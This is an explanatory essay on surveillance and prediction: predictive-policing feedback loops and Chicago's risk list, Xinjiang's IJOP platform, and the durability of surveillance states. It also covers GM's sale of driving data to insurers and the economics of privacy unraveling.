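The formula in the Ensign paper can test this. The table compares patrols based only on police-discovered crimes to patrols based half on those crimes and half on victim reports, assuming that victim reports match the real level of crime.

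| Districts compared | Busier district's share of crime | Its share of patrols, police finds only | Its share of patrols, with victim reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| Oakland's two busiest areas | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Oakland's busiest and a random area | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Victim reports remove most of the distortion, so the reply is largely right about the runaway version of the loop. But Ensign and colleagues stress that some distortion remains, and when they simulated PredPol with victim reports, its predictions still drifted. They proposed correcting for the extra records that extra patrols produce. If police spend 90% of their time in a district, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they find there. In the simulations, this brought patrols back into line with crime.

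The correction can't help if victims in some places report less. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. Software that assigned patrols in proportion to reports would send two thirds of them to the first district, even without any feedback. In a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on surveys from Bogotá, Colombia, predicted hot spots moved away from places with a lot of crime but little reporting, toward places with similar or less crime where people reported more. In the United States, victims report 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, so most simple assaults, rapes and sexual assaults would be missing from the data such a system uses.

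This error doesn't always affect the same people. Some American research has found that assaults are reported more often when both the attacker and the victim are Black, which could draw more patrols to Black neighborhoods. Elsewhere, residents who distrust the police may report fewer crimes and get less protection.

Dropping predictive software doesn't necessarily end the feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where crime has been concentrated. In four of the eight scenarios, new records came only from crimes that patrols found. In the other four, the methods also received reports of 40% of all crimes. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven scenarios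 and left the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighborhoods in five. The ordinary maps produced similar bias, but PredPol's bias grew faster, so it could have become the worse option in a longer run. In some scenarios, the police concentrated on White neighborhoods.

### Chicago's list of people

In 2012, Chicago's police began using a model to predict who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. They called the result the Strategic Subject List. The city's Office of Inspector General reviewed the last two versions in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

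A university team calculated the scores from records with the names removed, and the police then matched the scores to people. The scores depended on a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and illegal weapons, whether they had been shot or assaulted, and whether their involvement in crime was rising. One version also counted drug arrests and gang affiliation. Scores ran from 10 to 500, according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment*. The designers left out race, gender and neighborhood.

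The model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, for any offense. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people, equal to about a seventh of the city's population. Two years earlier, the police chief had said that 1,400 people were driving the city's gun violence. The list had about 285 times as many people.

The model could also miss people at high risk. A 2017 press analysis in the AI Incident Database found that having been shot or assaulted predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession. But people who had been shot and never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for them, although someone arrested for speeding could get a score.

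RAND evaluated the first version, which listed about 400 people, and published the results in 2016. People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One explanation is that officers used the list to look for suspects. The police replied that they were already using the fifth version. Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five.

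The inspector general found that the police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble for years kept their old scores. The data included crimes that people had supposedly committed after they died. Officers also misunderstood the scores. About 16% of the people scored were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang.

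Every police employee could look up a score, and the county sheriff also had access. In 2015, officers began writing scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could see them. Police also used scores to help choose whom to visit with warnings and offers of social services. People who had been visited could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had never been convicted of anything. The model counted arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges, so people could also get higher scores for crimes that no court had found they committed.

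The warning visits had a reasonable aim, and the Chicago police said that a score was only one of several factors in choosing whom to visit. But people on the list had no procedure for seeing their score, correcting it or getting off the list, and their score stayed the same even if a court threw out a charge against them. The model's poor accuracy limited what the police knew about the people on the list. It also made the lack of an appeal more harmful, because more of the scores were wrong.

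Chicago police ended the program in November 2019, after years of growing doubts about its accuracy. Money was also a factor. The federal grants, which had totaled $3.8 million, were running out, and the department had never obtained the algorithm from the university. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after years of protest, with its police chief citing the cost during the pandemic. Both cities stopped using their tools for everyone at once, without anyone having to challenge an individual score. In Chicago, the warning visits continued without the model. As late as June 2026, the police department's website still listed the model as a factor in choosing whom to visit.

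### What replaced the American tools

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, known for its gunshot detectors, took on Geolitica's engineers and customers. SoundThinking already sold software, descended from HunchLab, that suggests where to patrol. Place prediction therefore continued as one feature of a larger product.

Federal agents have moved toward flagging people by their behavior. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, reported that the Border Patrol uses license plate readers to track the travel of millions of American drivers. It passes information about vehicles it considers suspicious to local police, who pull the drivers over.

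In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol teams also examine people's financial activity. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes a stop in Montana in May. An analyst had noticed payments he associated with drug dealing and alerted the state highway patrol. An officer stopped the driver, officially for an obstructed license plate. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and later with intending to distribute marijuana found in the car.

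The driver's arrest doesn't show how often such flags are right, because there is little record of the people officers stop and release. It is also unclear how much of the work is done by software, since the Border Patrol's parent agency refuses to discuss its methods or data sources. This secrecy makes the flags harder to contest than Chicago's scores, because a driver who is told only about a license plate has no reason to ask what an analyst saw in his bank records.

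### British forces and the European ban

In February 2025, Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a 120-page report on crime prediction by British police. Amnesty found that at least 33 forces, almost three quarters of the total, had used such systems. Of these, 32 had predicted places and 11 had scored individuals. Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that the data reflect decades of discriminatory policing and that the systems break national and international human rights law. The count shows that the practice is widespread, but it combines forces that draw simple hot-spot maps with forces that score people.

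The government has also considered predicting killings. In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. Researchers were testing whether police and probation data could improve predictions of who would commit serious violence. The ministry said the work was for research only. Statewatch said the study used data on people who had never been convicted, but officials said it covered only people with at least one conviction.

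In August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for prototypes of a crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where offenses such as knife crime will happen. It wants the map to be working by 2030. Some police forces already have similar tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a West Midlands Police model for predicting knife crime as in use.

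The largest new program is PoliceAI, a national center meant to spread AI tools to all 43 forces in England and Wales. The Home Office announced £115 million for it in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. At its launch in June, the stated aims were faster investigations and less paperwork, which would free the equivalent of 3,000 officers (International Business Times UK's *PoliceAI* (2026)). Most of that is not prediction, but Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that forces also plan to share far more intelligence with one another, using tools that the American company Palantir is helping to develop. A predictive score could then draw on records from many forces rather than just one.

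The European Union's AI Act goes further and prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban doesn't cover predictions of where crime will happen, such as PredPol's.

Chicago's list would be a hard case under that rule. Its operators could argue that arrests are verifiable facts and that officers made the final decisions. Critics could answer that an arrest without a conviction proves little, and that a gang label is not a fact if officers get it wrong. Much would depend on the word "solely," because adding one relevant fact or a cursory human review might take a system outside the ban.

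British campaigners want safeguards as well as a ban on the worst systems. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for police to tell anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it. Amnesty makes a similar demand for as long as the tools remain legal. Notification would help a person with a wrong score more than a modest gain in accuracy would.

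## China's police data platforms and whether monitoring could become permanent

Chicago's police scored people mainly from arrest records, but police in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, built a platform that draws on almost everything the state can record about a person. They questioned, confined and detained people based on its alerts. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to a million people there in "political education" camps.

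The platform is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, obtained a copy of the phone app officials use to exchange information with it. Cure53, a Berlin security company, then reverse-engineered the app. The researchers could see what information the app collected and which alerts it could send. They did not log in or reach the central system, so they could not see how many alerts the app sent or how the central computers chose them.

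### What the platform flagged

Some of the platform's data comes from checkpoints, cameras (some with face recognition), and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also collects data from electricity meters and gas stations. Since July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card before buying fuel, so the platform can detect when the buyer is not the car's registered owner.

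Officials collect the rest of the data in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and a later campaign requires officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. They enter details such as a person's height, blood type, religious status and contacts abroad into the platform, which links everything to the person's national identity number.

When it detects something out of the ordinary, it sends an officer an "investigative mission." The app's code shows what could set one off:

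| What the platform noticed | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether it had bought an appliance, was renovating, or had no explanation |
| Someone bought fuel for another person's car | Why the two identities did not match |
| Someone had been abroad "too long" | Why they left, whom they knew there, and what was on their phone |
| Someone's relative had a new phone number | Why the relative had obtained it |
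| A phone, identity card or car had gone "off-grid" | Where it was and why it had disappeared |

The officer then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Rarely using the front door also counted as suspicious.

The Chinese government says these measures fight terrorism, and Xinjiang has had serious violence, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi. But most of the behavior on the list has no clear connection to terrorism, and much of it is legal in China.

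The last row of the table shows how the platform dealt with evasion. When an American leaves her phone at home, brokers get no new locations to sell. In Xinjiang, the platform had a record of where each phone, card and car normally appeared, so a missing signal alone could prompt a police visit. Switching phones was no safer. Police called one woman to ask how long she had had her number, and told her she was lying when she said 11 years. Frightened, she got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained them both.

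### What an alert led to

The app offered three actions for people the system flagged at checkpoints: collect information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. One man traveling back to Xinjiang had WhatsApp on his phone. The authorities took him to a camp, even though he explained that WhatsApp came on new phones in the country where he lived and his wife sent the receipt.

Others lost much of their freedom of movement without being in a camp. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in police detention for "disturbing social order." For a week after his release, he could go anywhere. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police told him to stay away from public places and said the list changed every day. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he spent weeks at home.

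According to leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to what they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

People in Xinjiang had no formal way to find out what the platform held about them, and those in the camps had no right to a lawyer. Leaving one's registered district without permission set off an alert, so moving away did not help. No court or newspaper was independent enough to help get the system shut down. All five routes out were therefore closed, or so dangerous that few people would try them.

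Xinjiang's police made monitoring very hard to escape with fairly simple software. Sania and colleagues included the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in their comparison because they found credible evidence that it uses machine learning or similar statistical methods. But Human Rights Watch concluded that much of it appeared to run on plain rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's owner, investigate." The monitoring was so hard to escape because there were so many checkpoints and officials, and no limit on what they could do.

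The app dates from November 2017, before language models could do much, but interest in such tools has continued. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help drafting a proposal for a tool to analyze the travel and police records of Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. The request is evidence of what someone wanted to build, but it is little evidence of what Chinese police now use. Running the earlier platform exhausted its operators, and one official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. A language model could plausibly take over some of that work, such as reading officers' written reports and deciding which alerts deserve a visit.

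### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

Police across China have bought surveillance technology, mostly under less extreme conditions. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this technology helps the government keep control. The researchers used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition firms. One contract in Heilongjiang Province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

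Police signed more contracts after unrest. When a prefecture, the level of government below a province, had about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual in one quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make face recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, some weather conditions made local unrest more likely. They tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that already owned more face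 recognition.

In a prefecture whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition technology than average, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did facial recognition contracts signed by public bodies such as schools and hospitals, so the result probably doesn't just reflect wealthier or better-run places.

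The estimate for face recognition is not very precise, and in two of the four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data cover only events that reached the news, so the numbers would look similar if police with better technology were also better at keeping protests out of the news. Censorship is a less likely explanation, though, because the researchers found the same pattern for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

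They also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after a firm's first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

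### Informants, grids and social credit

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks outsiders overestimate the role of technology in Chinese surveillance. In a 2024 interview with China Leadership Monitor about his book on the subject, he called labor and organization the backbone of the system. He estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as ordinary informants, mostly without pay, not counting the specialized informants the police recruit themselves.

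East Germany's secret police employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population. The same proportion in China would be 8.4 million, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), but the police bureau responsible for domestic political security probably has about 100,000 agents. China can manage with so few because the Communist Party has cells throughout society, and universities, state companies and neighborhood committees do much of the monitoring. Under grid management, the government divides areas into units of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who reports problems through an app.

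In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that surveillance technology is fairly easy to defeat with a mask or a phone wrapped in foil, but that informants are harder to avoid because nobody knows which colleague is one. He is probably too optimistic about masks, since the best algorithms could mostly recognize masked faces by 2020. His sources may also skew the comparison. He worked mainly from yearbooks in which local governments list their accomplishments, and he acknowledges that the technical details of the surveillance systems are highly classified. The yearbooks are therefore likely to contain more about informants than about software.

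Pei's case is stronger on what happens if the number of targets grows. He estimates that two large police and Party watch programs cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists that closely would take between 37 and 64 million people. He thinks a long economic slump that pushed another 1% of the population into protest could overwhelm the system. Local governments pay about 85% of domestic security costs, and a slump would cut their income just as they needed more watchers and better-maintained cameras.

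The protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 exposed a different weakness. They broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and authorities in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing. With faster software, they could have learned what was happening sooner, but they would still have been waiting for orders.

China's databases are also less unified than they may appear. When an identity card disappeared from the IJOP, an official could record that its owner had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasoned that the platform would already have had this information if it were connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China.

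Social credit differs even more from its reputation. China has no single nationwide score for its citizens, although Sania and colleagues describe social credit as AI surveillance used for "behavioral scoring," and many foreigners understand it that way. It is mostly a collection of records and blacklists, many of them about companies, and some cities have tried their own point schemes. The best-known blacklist covers people who fail to comply with court judgments, usually over debts, and can prevent them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets.

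Being on such a list can still be humiliating. Schneier on Security describes Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard showed his face, name and identity number and labeled him untrustworthy. Pei thinks grid management is more likely to succeed than social credit, which he considers much harder to build.

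### Why dictatorships have ended

People in Xinjiang could not end the surveillance system through elections or lawsuits, but governments can fall, and their surveillance may end when they do. The strongest claim about monitoring is that technology could make that impossible too.

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people, against their wishes, into willing servants of the state. A government that wanted only obedience could therefore last with much less violence, especially if it knew whom to threaten.

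The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan mainly asks whether this was inherent or accidental. In extracts published on Bet On It as *What the Future Holds*, he emphasizes succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its control over daily life after Mao. A founder's successors must be willing to continue the system, but a regime that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them. Future leaders who see how people live there may lose faith in the system. The regime can avoid this by isolating them, but then the country falls behind its rivals.

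Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solves the problem of succession, and that the most dangerous political change would be a move toward world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. According to Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk of totalitarian rule that lasts indefinitely at below 1%. Both figures are guesses, and they measure slightly different things.

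North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the idea that succession brings such regimes down. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice. The country is isolated and very poor, consequences that Caplan described. Its survival suggests that a regime willing to accept poverty can outlast its founder even without advanced technology.

### Whether AI removes the weaknesses

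80,000 Hours argues that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage, help it find resistance movements early, and carry on a dictator's aims after his death. An AI system doesn't age, and error-correction techniques could keep its goals from changing.

That last proposal would require a dictator to trust the software more than any person. Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system will pursue the goals they intend, so giving it control of an army would be risky. Someone would also have to maintain the machines and could alter them. It is easier to imagine a more modest use, in which a successor inherits a working surveillance system and a small staff to run it, and needs fewer allies than earlier rulers did.

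Splits among leaders are harder to prevent. Pei says only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping. Monitoring can help a ruler watch them, as the IJOP app did on a small scale when it recorded officials' locations and scored their performance. But whoever runs the monitoring can use it against rivals or the ruler, and better tools increase that danger as well as the ruler's ability to watch insiders.

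Monitoring also depends on people willing to act on what it finds. East Germany had one of the most intrusive secret police forces in history, and in October 1989 it knew that people were marching in Leipzig. But the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better information would not have changed that decision. AI reduces the number of people a government needs to watch everybody, and the lower police hiring in *AI-tocracy* is a sign of this. So far, AI has done much less to replace the people who make arrests, though 80,000 Hours warns that autonomous weapons could let one person control whole armies.

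Surveillance states remain under threat from foreign examples as long as freer countries exist. Xinjiang's authorities seem to have understood this, since their police platform treated relatives abroad and foreign messaging apps as grounds for suspicion. China can't treat foreign contact this way nationwide without damaging the trade and research it depends on. This weakness would disappear only if such rule spread to nearly every country, which no single government can bring about through surveillance.

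### Monitoring everyone to prevent catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described circumstances in which people might want universal monitoring. He argues that most inventions have been beneficial or mixed, but one could by default destroy the civilization that discovers it. His example is a weapon that can destroy a city and that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries. Threats of punishment would not stop everyone. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon whatever the consequences, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

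Bostrom argues that only extremely effective preventive policing could deal with this. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag," a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

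Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for surveillance cameras suggests that the cost of analysis would not be an obstacle for long. On his assumptions, interpreting one image per second would cost $3,150 per person a year now and $31.50 in two years. The tags, network and officers would cost extra.

Accuracy would be a bigger problem. Even if the software recognized all 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flagged only one other person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking up that many innocent people after losing a few great cities. Public support is hard to imagine before then, when it would be needed most.

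Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He acknowledges that monitoring on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to show there was a better way. Caplan objects that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes may be creating a greater one. They disagree about whether a black ball or a permanent tyranny is likelier, and neither has ever happened. Bostrom also warns that monitoring might expand gradually because each step is convenient, until a government needs only one more step to complete it. This could happen even without a black ball.

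### Chilling effects

A democracy could also become less able to change even if no one seizes power. In their July 2026 essay, Schneier and Penney argue that AI surveillance will discourage the people who start moral change. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful or harmless because they fear the consequences of being seen. Penney identifies four things that strengthen it, each adding to the others: surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority.

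Interviews from Xinjiang fit this account, particularly its point about uncertainty. One man said that people didn't know which apps or web pages were illegal, and many others said they no longer told relatives or neighbors anything of substance. Because Xinjiang also had camps, we can't tell from the interviews how much monitoring alone would silence people. Penney's earlier research is more relevant to democracies. He found a sudden, statistically significant drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Reading about terrorism was legal before and after, and few readers had reason to think anyone would punish them.

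Schneier and Penney go further and say that if surveillance discourages enough experimentation, social progress becomes impossible. There is some historical reason to doubt this. The FBI and local police kept files on gay Americans in the 1950s, and many lost their jobs, but a gay rights movement formed anyway. Schneier and Penney can reply that informants and paper files missed most people, while AI would miss few.

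Even if AI missed nobody, change could begin in places with less monitoring. Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana in 2012, while it remained illegal under federal law and in every other state, and other states could then see the results. Caplan's point about foreign examples therefore also applies within a democracy. Monitoring does not silence everyone even in China, where people joined the 2022 protests despite street cameras and the phones they carried.

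## Connected cars and insurance prices

Car insurance is a fair test of the economists' argument that competition protects people who dislike tracking. A driver pays both a carmaker and an insurer, and can switch to a competitor of either. Insurers also have a sound reason to want driving data, because people who speed and brake late cost them more.

Most new cars have a built-in mobile connection, which manufacturers use for navigation, diagnostics and calling an ambulance after a crash. General Motors (GM) sells these services as OnStar. From 2016 to 2024 GM also ran Smart Driver, a program that recorded how people drove. The company marketed it as a way to become a safer driver.

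### One trip, from the brake pedal to the premium

Suppose a hospital cleaner in the Smart Driver program leaves work at 1 a.m. and brakes hard when a dog runs into the road. Her Chevrolet sends GM the time, the location and the hard braking, but nothing about the dog. Volvoikar (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission alleged GM collected such data as often as every three seconds. GM also recorded late-night driving, rapid acceleration and speeds over 80 miles an hour.

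GM sold these records to two data brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics. The sales began in 2020, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026). The brokers compiled reports on individual drivers, typically covering six months, and sold them to insurers. An insurer could see how often someone drove, when each trip began and ended, how often she braked or accelerated sharply, and whether she broke the speed limit. When the cleaner renews her policy, the insurer's pricing software may count the night shift and the braking against her. She can't mention the dog, because she doesn't know the insurer has the record.

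The New York Times exposed the sales in 2024. Hill's *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* described Kenn Dahl, a software company owner near Seattle who had never been responsible for an accident. In 2022 the price of insuring his leased Chevrolet Bolt rose by 21%, and an agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor. According to ZDNET, the report he requested from LexisNexis was 258 pages long and listed 640 trips that he or his wife had made in six months, or about three and a half a day. Norfolk's plate readers photographed Lee Schmidt's car at the same rate, but only when he passed a camera, while the Dahls' report included every trip.

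Dahl's quotes from other insurers were high too. He was free to switch, but the competitors could buy the same report.

Insurance prices were rising for most Americans at the time, so the report may explain only part of his increase. Another driver's premium rose 80% after GM shared her records. These cases can't show how common such increases were, and some careful drivers may have paid less because of their data. Many drivers learned of the tracking only when an insurer canceled their policy or raised their premium, according to the complaint described in The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*.

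Most people had joined Smart Driver at a dealership while buying a car. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that dealership staff allegedly received bonuses for enrolling customers, and that GM ranked dealerships by enrollment. One sign-up covered both OnStar and Smart Driver. GM had promised not to give insurers the data without permission, yet its contracts with data brokers indicated that the brokers planned to sell it to insurers. GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them. When it noticed the mistake, it removed them from the program without telling them, and allegedly left their old data with the brokers and insurers.

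GM earned about $20 million from the sales. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states' case covers nearly 10.3 million drivers, so GM made at most about $2 per driver.

### The cases against GM and Allstate

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced its first complaint over data from connected cars, alleging that GM had used a misleading enrollment process and sold precise location and driving data without drivers' consent. The settlement, which became final a year later, bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behavior data to consumer reporting agencies, a legal category that includes LexisNexis and Verisk. For 20 years GM must get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. It must also let American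 consumers request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and opt out of most collection.

The order carried no fine, but each later violation could cost GM up to $51,744 (Fortune, 2025). The states did collect money, including $12.75 million that GM agreed to pay in California in May 2026, the largest fine so far under that state's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026). California also required GM to delete most of the driving data it still held and to ask the two brokers to delete theirs.

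On October 29, 2026, 35 states and the District of Columbia announced a $220 million settlement with GM. Stempel (2026), in *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*, reports that GM must also limit the driving data it collects. GM did not admit liability in either state settlement. It had shut down Smart Driver and ended its arrangements with LexisNexis and Verisk in 2024, after the public outcry.

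The two state settlements cost GM $220 million, more than eleven times what it earned from the sales. Drivers get none of that money as restitution. Those who want compensation have to rely on a nationwide class action in federal court in Georgia against GM, OnStar and both brokers. According to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026), GM argues that its user terms and privacy statement permitted the sharing. In April 2026 the judge dismissed some claims but allowed the breach-of-contract claim to proceed.

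Texas sued GM separately in 2024, and the case is continuing. The state alleges that insurers used the data to raise premiums, drop customers and refuse coverage (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Accuses GM, OnStar of Violating Drivers’ Data Privacy*, 2024). It is seeking a jury trial, penalties of up to $10,000 per offense and a court order to delete the data.

Insurers can also monitor driving through phones. In January 2025 Texas sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that Arity paid app developers to include its tracking code and used it to record the movements of more than 45 million Americans. Allstate replied that Arity collects data with people's consent. An old car with no mobile connection would not protect its driver from this method. Phone tracking may be less accurate than tracking through the car, since it is hard to determine from phone data whether the owner is driving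 or riding in a taxi. Allstate is still expanding the business. *Arity to acquire transport intelligence firm Inrix* (Sooknanan, 2026) reports that Arity agreed in October to buy nearly all the assets of Inrix, which sells traffic data.

### How unraveling works

GM now has to ask drivers before it collects their data. Whether that protects them depends on what happens to people who say no.

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) begins with Tom Goodwin, who gladly let Progressive, a large insurer, put a monitor in his Chevrolet Tahoe in return for up to 25% off his premium. GMAC Insurance was already using OnStar data to offer discounts for low mileage. Peppet, a law professor at the University of Colorado, was worried about the drivers who refused such offers. If careful drivers accept, insurers may start to assume that the rest have something to hide.

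Economists illustrate the logic with crates of oranges. A crate holds up to 100 oranges. Only the seller knows how many, and the law punishes lying but allows silence. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because buyers would pay a silent seller less. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too. This continues until even a seller with one orange gains nothing by staying silent.

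The same process can happen with car insurance. Suppose five drivers have expected costs of $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year. The insurer charges each driver who shares her data her own expected cost, and charges the rest the average expected cost of those who don't share.

1. At first nobody shares data, and all five pay $800.
2. The two safest drivers would pay only $400 and $600 if they shared their data, so they do.
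3. The average cost of the remaining three is $1,000. The $800 driver can now save $200 by sharing.
4. The average of the last two is $1,100, so the $1,000 driver shares as well. The insurer then knows that the last driver costs $1,200.

The result changes if drivers value their privacy, because they will then share only if the saving exceeds that value.

| Value each driver puts on privacy | Drivers who share | Price for the others |
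|---|---|---|
| $0 | All five, in effect | $1,200 |
| $150 | Those costing $400, $600 and $800 | $1,100 |
| $250 | Those costing $400 and $600 | $1,000 |
| $450 | None | $800 |

At $150, the process stops after three drivers have shared. The $1,000 driver would save only $100 by sharing, so she doesn't, and she and the $1,200 driver each pay $1,100. At $450, the process never starts, because even the safest driver would save only $400.

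If the $600 driver values his privacy at $250, he would refuse to share his data if he were deciding alone, because sharing would save him only $200. But when the $400 driver shares, the price for drivers who don't share rises to $900, and the $600 driver could save $300 by sharing. Another customer's decision has made privacy too expensive for him, though he values it as much as before.

Drivers as a group end up worse off in this example. The insurer collects $4,000 in every row of the table, so a discount for one driver means an increase for others. If each driver values privacy at $150, the safest driver gains $250 after subtracting that amount, and the next safest gains $50. The $800 driver pays the same as at the start but gives up privacy worth $150. The two silent drivers each pay $300 more. The total loss is $450, which equals the value of the privacy that three drivers gave up.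 Monitoring could still benefit drivers as a group if it made them drive more safely, which the example leaves out.

Peppet concludes that giving people control over their data, the usual remedy in privacy law, can't prevent unraveling, because an insurer can ask them to share the data they control. He quotes an executive at a company that was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, who expected everyone to join eventually because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

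His alternatives are rules against asking for the information, disclosing it, or using it. Frank Pasquale's review of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives a health example of a rule against use. If insurers can't turn away people with existing illnesses, patients have less reason to worry about who sees their records. California has a similar rule for car insurance. Insurers may check a driver's mileage electronically but may not base prices on braking or speed, so a driver who refuses to have her braking and speed monitored reveals nothing her insurer could legally use.

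### What drivers did when an insurer asked

In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a major American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount on later premiums in return for a short period of monitoring. They matched the insurer's records with its competitors' prices to estimate what each driver would have paid elsewhere.

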